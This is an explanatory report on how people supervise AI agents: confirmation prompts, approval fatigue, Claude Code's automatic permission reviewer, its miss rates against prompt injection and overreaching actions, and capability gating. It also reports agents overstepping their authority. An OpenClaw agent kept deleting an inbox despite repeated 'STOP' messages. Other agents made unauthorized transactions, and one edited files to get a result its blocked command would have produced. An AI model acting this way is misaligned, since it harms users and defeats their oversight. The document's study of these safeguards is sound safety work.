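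Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lets people supervise from a distance. Its Chrome extension clicks, types and fills in forms using the accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that users can start a task in a browser tab and finish it in the desktop, web or mobile app. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, a task started on a phone can also run in the browser of the user's desktop app, as long as the app is open and online. The user may then be away from the screen where the agent is working, and Anthropic could not tell from page focus on that computer whether they were following along on the phone.

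### Asking before acting

With nobody required to watch, more depends on the confirmation requests that Operator already had. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before taking actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The user needs to be attentive only when the agent asks, rather than continuously as in watch mode, and the agent waits for an answer.

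To measure the need for such safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, without any safeguards. The model made 13 errors. Users could have easily reversed eight within minutes, but the other five were possibly severe or hard to undo. The model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of such serious errors could plausibly be about 2 to 11 percent.

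OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from errors by about 90 percent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that called for it. Later models have had similar results, including GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

| Model or product | Date | Asked when it should have (%) | Asked before financial transactions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
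| Operator | January 2025 | 92 | Not given |
| Operator with the o3 model | May 2025 | 94 | 100 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93 | 98 |

The tests may have changed over time, so small differences mean little. OpenAI also considers the 91 percent for ChatGPT agent an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were mistakes in the evaluation.

These percentages measure how often the agent asks, not whether the user reads the question. Suppose the agent asks before a share r of its harmful mistakes, and the user catches a share c of those. Confirmations then prevent r × c of the harm. If r is 0.92 and the user catches every mistake they are asked about, confirmations prevent 92 percent of the harm, close to OpenAI's figure of 90 percent. If the user catches only half, confirmations prevent 46 percent, and the five serious errors per 100 tasks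 fall to 2.7 instead of 0.4. OpenAI did not publish the calculation behind its figure, but it is hard to see how it could be that high unless users catch nearly every mistake.

When the agent fails to ask, the user has to notice the mistake and be able to stop it. Willison quotes a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, who had told it to confirm before acting and then saw it start deleting her inbox. She sent it four messages in three minutes, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW," but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She was paying attention but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

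In its tests of Astra, OpenAI also compared how agents behaved with and without written instructions on when to ask. The tasks used realistic workplace software and included deliberate traps, such as ambiguous instructions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the written instructions cut the rate of harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, and unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For Astra, the overall rate was already 3.4 percent and fell only to 3.0, and data leaks did not fall.

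This is better evidence than a count of questions because it is about what the agent did. It also suggests that asking prevents fewer errors as models improve. Users of a better agent will mostly see requests to approve actions that are fine, which could make them less watchful, as constant reliability did in the flight-simulator experiment.

Developers can also reduce how often the agent has to wait for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the model can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. The agent therefore doesn't pause just because the user has looked away, but the model has to judge correctly which decisions are consequential.

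None of these figures measures how often users notice an agent's errors while watching it or when it asks them to confirm something. Researchers could test this using the method of the flight-simulator study. They could have people use an agent for several hours, plant a wrong recipient or a wrong amount in a few of its actions, and count how many of these errors users catch with watch mode, with confirmations and with neither.

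## Permission prompts, approval fatigue and automatic reviewers

Anthropic has run an experiment of this kind, planting a dangerous action and counting how many people noticed. It used Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so a programmer could get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of those prompts with an automatic reviewer.

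### How users treat the prompts

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules are so broad that the agent can run almost anything.

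Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt with perfect judgment will approve 99.9 percent of them. Plans aren't a fair comparison, because a user can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

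Approving prompts by reflex resembles how drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to nudge the wheel just enough to end a warning. Bypassing the prompts is more like buying a device that defeats the torque sensor. But Anthropic itself offers the bypass for isolated environments where the agent can do little damage, so some people who bypass the prompts are using the option as intended.

Users who read a prompt may still not learn what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems. The uninformative prompts usually showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine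 whatever the script contains. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often bypassing prompts leads to harm.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

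The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the reviewer blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed. If a person had also checked everything the reviewer allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

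Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but some of it could come from differences between testers. Those who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner and may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, because they let more than four in five through even early in a session.

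The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic ran it to evaluate its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have destroyed anything they cared about, and some may have guessed that the environment was safe. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. These problems can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the reviewer, but 13.6 percent may be a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands programmers catch in their own work.

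### What programmers say about their own habits

Independent surveys also suggest that many developers approve AI agents' actions without much scrutiny. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64 percent of 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading files containing passwords or other sensitive data to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

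Being careful with code did not seem to make developers much more careful with approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent). Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Like Mackworth's radar observers, these developers don't seem to need more urging to be careful.

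For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skimmed them and 21 percent that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

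But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 82 percent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. So some quick approvals reflect a reasonable judgment that little can go wrong. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Dangerous commands are also hard to notice because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe's *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), people watched road clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each contained a hazard. They missed 18 percent of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40 percent when 4 percent did. In a later experiment, cutting the frequency from 10 to 1 percent raised the miss rate from 37 to 57 percent.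 Telling people about the effect and asking them to watch for rare hazards made no significant difference.

Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion for reporting a hazard became stricter. False alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent in the first experiment. The stricter criterion is partly sensible, because a doubtful case is more likely to be harmless when nearly everything is harmless. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this shift as a consistent finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, an analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications.

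A recent experiment supports a different explanation, mind-wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. If that also holds for permission prompts, a clearer description of the danger won't help a user who is thinking about something else.

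Feedback seems to matter too. In the road experiments, the effect disappeared when participants no longer learned after each clip whether they had been right. Users of a coding agent get a kind of feedback because usually nothing bad happens after they approve a command, and each time this may teach them that approving is safe.

Competing work, as well as rarity, probably contributed to the testers missing 86 percent of the commands. The testers had programming to finish, whereas the people watching road clips had been asked to look for hazards and had nothing else to do. People in the flight-simulator experiment also missed more when they had competing work.

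Dangers can also be much rarer than 1 in 100. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which uses millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport baggage, reports that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Training doesn't solve the problem, since radiologists and professional baggage screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

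*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project in which researchers tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A developer could copy this by occasionally showing a harmless test prompt and telling users when they had wrongly approved it. But this would add prompts for people who already get too many, and might lead them to reject more safe actions.

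### How the automatic reviewer works

Anthropic introduced its alternative, auto mode, in early 2026. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer option for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but still recommended isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. It is now the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

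Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions are exempt from review. The agent can read and search files freely, because this changes nothing, and can edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. The user's narrow rules still apply, but the system sets aside any that are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step. If the second check also finds the action dangerous, the system blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running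 without an interface for asking the user.

With an automatic reviewer, escalation begins when an agent keeps attempting actions the reviewer flags as dangerous, whereas in cars it begins when the driver is inattentive. The user's attention matters only at the end of the reviewer's escalation.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't check where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job the agent proposes to cancel.

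The table shows Anthropic's published error rates. An overreaching action is one that goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Test | Fast filter alone (%) | Both checks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6 | 17 |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Lengthening the timer in a driver monitoring system has the same effect. The test included only 52 real overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The actions also came from Anthropic staff, whose work may not resemble other people's.

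In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

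### Five prompts instead of a thousand

An automatic reviewer could also decide which actions deserve a prompt. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the agent asks the user only about the actions the reviewer flags. If the reviewer catches 89 percent of dangerous actions and raises false alarms on 0.4 percent of safe ones, then out of 1,000 actions it will flag on average:

- 1 × 0.89 = 0.89 dangerous actions
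- 999 × 0.004 ≈ 4.0 safe actions

The user gets about 5 prompts instead of 1,000, and the share that concern a real danger rises from 0.1 percent to about 18 percent (0.89 ÷ 4.89).

The two rates come from different tests, the 89 percent from clearly dangerous commands in the tester study and the 0.4 percent from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. Using the 83 percent catch rate for real overreaching actions instead changes the result only slightly, to 17 percent. The result depends far more on how common dangerous actions are assumed to be. About 2 percent of the prompts involve a dangerous action if 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, rising to about 69 percent if 1 in 100 is.

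The user never sees the 11 percent of dangerous actions that the reviewer misses. Someone who would catch more than 89 percent of dangerous actions by reading every prompt is therefore safer reading all 1,000. Someone who catches 13.6 percent, like the testers, does better reading only the 5 flagged prompts if they catch more than about 15.3 percent of the dangerous actions among them (0.136 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.153). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, through modeling rather than tests on people, that asking someone who is getting tired more often can make the outcome less safe.

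The closest experiment offers only limited evidence that people read permission prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action. In another, an automatic reviewer approved 8 harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that overreached.

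The first group blocked 60 percent of the overreaching actions and the second blocked 54 percent, so raising the share of prompts that mattered from 39 to 70 percent did not make people noticeably more careful. But 39 and 70 percent are both far above 0.1 or even 18 percent, and the study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to form a habit.

Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The groups read descriptions in plain language, had no other work to do, and saw a questionable action every few prompts. These actions were also milder than the testers' commands, and not everyone would object to them. In the first group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked 68 percent of the other questionable actions. People can evidently supervise an agent reasonably well when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing.

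A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked only 40 percent of all overreaching actions, so letting users write their own rules may not improve on prompts either.

### What the reviewer misses

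The calculation also depends on how well the reviewer handles difficult cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The system missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 37 percent of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which are exempt from review. For example, when the agent lacked the usual command for a cleanup job, it edited files to get the same result.

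Even among the 160 actions that the reviewer did check, it blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones but only 29.7 percent of those that went too far. At these rates, the user in the example would get about 319 prompts. Only 0.09 percent of them would matter, which is no higher a share than if the user were asked about every action.

Ji and colleagues chose unusually hard tasks, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. But the tasks required judging whether the user's request covered a particular action, and Anthropic found that most of the reviewer's misses involved the same judgment.

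Other dangers don't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it may be harmless in one project and erase the source code in another. A reviewer that judges only the text of the command can't tell which it will do, and neither can a person reading a permission prompt.

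To test this, they built 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, and paired each with a version in which the same tool was harmless. With Claude Code's review procedure, 63 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They replaced that procedure with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated environment that it can restore, records what changed and gives that record to the reviewer. Harm fell to 7 percent, and Caper blocked only 2 percent of the harmless versions. The experiment used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the 63 percent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a sent email.

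A record of an action's effects might help people too. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. A prompt could similarly list the files a command would delete.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared the automatic reviewer with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic reviewer. Harm is a more relevant measure than the number of blocked commands. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also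 apply only to flagged sessions.

Two outside companies tested the reviewer against attacks at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic made changes, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the reviewer improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

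One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, though, a session of 26 safe actions would also have a 10 percent chance of a block. To learn how much the reviewer helps, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

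Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. When it introduced the automatic reviewer, it wrote that switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The tester study suggests that few people check that carefully when prompts are frequent. Manual review of high-stakes changes is more likely to work if the agent asks for it rarely and shows what each change will do.

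## Matching an agent's capabilities to attention and context

If an agent is to ask the user rarely, it needs a rule for which actions to ask about, and capability gating is one way to supply it. A gate, which is software between the agent and its tools, checks each proposed action and allows it only under stated conditions. Those conditions can cover how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, where the agent is working, and whether the user is paying attention.

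### From a proposed action to a decision

When it designed Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask the user before buying a pair of shoes, where a mistake would mostly be annoying. OpenAI barred it from trading stocks and trained it to refuse other high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. It refused in 94 percent of test cases.

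*Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) combines measures like these by taking the worst of three scores, including one for how hard the action is to undo and one for how widely its effects spread. This prevents two good scores from hiding a very bad one, as they could in an average. But it also makes an email that just says "thanks" look risky, because nobody can unsend it. It seems better to score the harm that would remain after the user had tried to undo a mistake.

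The gate also has to consider where the details of an action came from. An account number that the user typed is safer than one the agent found in an email, which an attacker could have written. A simple gate could combine the two inputs like this:

| Harm left after trying to undo a mistake | Details from the user or a trusted record | Details from outside content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Allow | Allow |
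| Minor | Allow | Ask |
| Serious | Ask | Require active review |
| Extreme, or action outside the agent's limits | Refuse | Refuse |

"Ask" means an ordinary permission prompt. In an active review, the user must show that they have understood the consequence, for example by entering who will receive a payment. If the user doesn't respond, the action waits.

Whether an approval counts depends on evidence that the user is paying attention. One click is normally enough for an ordinary prompt, but if the user has just approved several prompts too quickly to have read them, the gate can require active review of the next one. A refused action stays blocked even if the user is attentive, just as Ford's hands-free mode won't start on a road outside its map even if the driver is watching the road.

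### A design domain for an agent

The gate can refuse actions outside the agent's limits only if those limits are in a form that software can check. Carmakers set such limits in a car's operational design domain. Under the standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), these can include restrictions on the time of day. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general, with categories such as the application and the people involved.

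*AI-GRACE* (2026) describes something close to this for agents, which it calls an operating envelope. The envelope sets out which actions the agent may take, which it may not, and which need approval, for particular accounts, data, tools and outside parties. It also limits the agent's use of resources and how long its authority lasts. For an agent that handles email and bills at a small business, the limits might correspond to a car's as follows:

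| Limit for a car | Limit for the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Road type | The work mailbox and one payment account |
| Maximum speed | 50 emails and $5,000 in payments a day |
| Time of day | Weekdays, until the end of the month |
| Weather | No payments while the mailbox shows signs of an attack |

As with cars, it matters whether anything enforces the limits. An agent can ignore an instruction to stay within its role, just as a driver can ignore a warning in the owner's manual. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has been told to act as a research analyst but can still construct a valid order for a stockbroker. A gate can withhold permission to place the order whatever the agent tries.

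Software can enforce a list of accounts more exactly than a car can detect a slippery road. The "weather" row is much harder to enforce, because no list covers everything an email might contain and a hostile message can look ordinary. An agent's domain can therefore be used to limit what an attack achieves more reliably than to detect one.

Other proposals classify agents by how much they involve the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels. At the first, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, the user shares the work with the agent. At the third, the user gives advice, and at the fourth, the user only approves certain actions or resolves problems. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or shut it off in an emergency. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels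 and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow task. They suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the developer added a tool, the agent would need a new certificate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes certificates that tie a version of an agent to its test evidence.

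A single level is too coarse for deciding which actions need approval, though, because an agent can reasonably read email without asking and still need approval to spend money. *AI-GRACE* handles this by keeping separate conditions for each action in a mixed task.

Products still fell short of this in mid-2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They looked for systems that demand little effort from users, define permissions formally, and enforce them with ordinary code or the user's own decision rather than a model's judgment. None of the 21 fully achieved all three. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since retired, could open Gmail in its remote browser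 but gave users no way to set permissions for Gmail.

### An inbox and an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small business tells her agent to answer the morning's email and pay any bill that is due. One customer wants to know when a delivery will arrive. There is also an invoice for $2,400 from a printing company that she has never paid before. The gate in the first table would treat the steps like this:

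| Step | Harm left after a mistake | Source of the details | Decision | Interruptions so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the inbox | None | User | Allow | 0 |
| Draft a reply | None | Email | Allow | 0 |
| Send the reply | Minor | Email | Ask | 1 |
| Pay the invoice | Serious | Email | Require active review | 2 |

Reading the inbox changes nothing, so the agent doesn't need to ask for permission. OpenAI's watch mode would have required her to supervise this step because the mailbox is sensitive. The gate instead lets the agent read unsupervised, but treats every address, amount and account number it finds there as outside content. This protects her only if the gate also controls every way the agent could send that information out.

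An email draft stays in the user's account, where she can delete it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses "draft but do not send" as an example of what it calls a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely within the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone or does nothing. Users may still want a stricter rule. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking when they had selected "Needs approval." The draft did no harm, but it is hard to trust a setting that doesn't work as labeled.

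The gate shows her the recipient, the text and any attachments before the reply goes out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends describing an action's actual effect like this instead of only asking whether to continue. The software should take these details from the pending email itself, because an agent under an attacker's control could describe the email misleadingly.

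A user may not want to approve every reply to the same customer. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-ons to agents, lets users allow an action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session keeps the original restrictions, so permission to reply to one customer doesn't have to become permission to email strangers. But the evaluation of *SkillGuard* left out these prompts, so it doesn't show how well people choose among the options.

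The payment could cost her $2,400, and the account number came from an email, so the gate requires her to enter the payee and the amount before the money moves. This could catch an extra zero or a payment to the wrong company. It wouldn't catch a fraudster who had copied a real invoice and changed the account number, because she could enter both details correctly and still pay the wrong person. She would need to call the printing company on a number she already had, since attention alone wouldn't tell her that the account number was wrong.

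The agent could also schedule the payment for the next day, so that she has time to cancel it. The delay reduces the harm only if someone is likely to notice a mistake before the payment goes through.

Even in this small case, an agent that asked at every step would interrupt her four times, and the gate cuts that to two. The difference grows over a day. Suppose the agent reads 40 emails, drafts and sends 10 replies, and pays three saved payees and one new one. If it asked about everything, it would prompt her 64 times (40 + 10 + 10 + 4). With the gate, it would prompt her 14 times, for the 10 replies and the four payments. She could also allow small payments to saved payees and replies without attachments to regular contacts. If these covered all three saved payees and eight of the replies, only three prompts would remain.

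Those last 11 prompts disappear because she has accepted some risk. An attacker who took over a regular contact's account could use the exception to get information out of her mailbox. An automatic reviewer could check the text of these replies. The gate should still enforce daily totals, since many small payments can add up to a large one.

Checking partway through a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

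Their model compares the time a check takes with the work it saves. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error, and an error means redoing everything from that step to the next check. Ignoring new errors in the repeated work, the agent repeats about 2.4 steps on average if the user checks only at the end. Adding a check after step five reduces that to about 1.4, so the extra check saves time if it takes less time than one step.

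The most time-efficient point for a check isn't always the safest. A model that minimizes time could put a check after a payment, where it would be of little use. A gate has to place checks before actions that are hard to undo, even if this slows the task.

### What counts as evidence of attention

The gate can check for evidence that the user has read and understood a prompt, but no kind of evidence proves this directly. The comparison below relies partly on judgment, especially about privacy.

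| Evidence | What it shows | How easily it becomes a habit | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse or keyboard activity | Someone, or a device, is active | Very easily | Low |
| Time on the text | The user had time to read it | Easily, by waiting | Low |
| Restating the consequence | The user handled the important details | Less easily | Low |
| Seeded test prompts | The user catches mistakes like the planted ones | Less easily, if the tests look real | Moderate, because it creates a performance record |
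| Webcam gaze | The user's eyes pointed near the text | Easily | High |

Response time is better evidence of inattention than of attention. A 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who approves it in one second almost certainly hasn't read it all, but someone who approves it after 15 seconds may have been doing something else. Forcing people to wait has had mixed results. It has helped them notice changes in security dialogs, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites earlier work in which a delay before people could answer did not eliminate the extra misses in searches for rare targets.

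The evidence is stronger for making people interact with the important information. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this with people recruited online to review games. One website asked them to install what looked like a Microsoft plugin, and some saw a suspicious publisher's name, "Miicr0s0ft." The researchers tried several ways to draw attention to the name, including making people wait while it gradually appeared, move the mouse across it, or retype it. Their preferred designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

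In another experiment, the researchers showed people the same dialog many times, then put essential information in a field that had been irrelevant. People who had to wait or do something before continuing were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

That experiment didn't measure how much harm the repetition itself had done. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw fewer repetitions. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. There was no such decline with the two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

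These results are encouraging for active review, but they come from short experiments rather than months of work. People can also retype a name mechanically, like the plant operators who wrote down readings without noticing them. The researchers expected retyping to be quite annoying and suggested it for situations where a mistake would be particularly serious. Retyping therefore suits the $2,400 payment much better than the customer reply.

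Seeded tests measure whether people catch planted mistakes. Many airports use them for baggage screeners, whose machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners find out afterward that the image was a test, and in the European Union those who miss too many must have more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images.

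That score may overstate the screeners' performance because some of the tests are recognizable. When 51 screeners rated 600 images, they judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view. They found these problems in 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with bags. An agent's test prompts would have to look like its real ones, or users would learn to recognize the tests rather than catch the agent's mistakes.

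Tests can also improve detection, but only of similar targets. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people looked for two rare letters, and mixing in known targets raised the share they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. In another, the tests included only one of the two letters, and people got no better at finding the other. Test prompts about deleting files may therefore not help users notice a wrong payee.

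Frequent tests would undo some of the gate's benefit. In these experiments, the researchers added 50 tests to every 150 or 250 ordinary searches. A user who sees three real prompts a day could reasonably get about one test a week. After a year, an estimate of the share of mistakes she catches would still be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. Someone using an agent at home can also turn the tests off, whereas an airport can require a screener to retrain.

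A webcam adds little for how much it intrudes on privacy. If it were as accurate as Ford's tracker, with errors of up to 4.1 degrees, its estimate of where someone is looking on a screen 60 centimeters away could be off by 4.3 centimeters, or several lines of text. More precise tracking wouldn't solve the problem either, because people can miss what they look at directly. In the first of the letter experiments above, which used a laboratory eye tracker, people missed 32 percent of the targets without the tests, and they had looked directly at nearly half of the ones they missed.

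### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car at 75 mph covers about 33 meters a second and can't safely just stop, so its monitor has to detect inattention almost immediately. The business owner's agent can leave the invoice unpaid until the afternoon. An agent therefore rarely needs to monitor the user's attention continuously, and can ask for evidence of attention when the user approves an action.

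Some tasks are harder to interrupt than others. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, the records may be in a worse state than if it had never started. Developers need to build in points where the agent can stop safely, and have it ask its questions before the work begins. Approval requests can also pile up while an agent waits for a response. Someone who returns from a day off to 30 of them may approve them all at once.

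A driver supervises one car, but a user can run many agents. If five agents each ask six questions an hour, the user gets a question every two minutes on average. Limits on each agent also add up, so five agents that may each spend $1,000 can spend $5,000 together. *AI-GRACE* therefore applies its limits to concurrent actions and their combined effect.

When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent's instructions come from the first but can look as if the user had authorized them. In Anthropic's auto mode, a reviewer checks the task at the handoff and checks the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

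An agent's user also may not understand a command even after reading it carefully, whereas a driver needs no special training to recognize a stopped car. The business owner can judge whether she ordered any printing, but perhaps not whether a change to her mail server is safe. Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for users, involving them can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The agent should then show the user the action's likely effect or ask someone with the right expertise.

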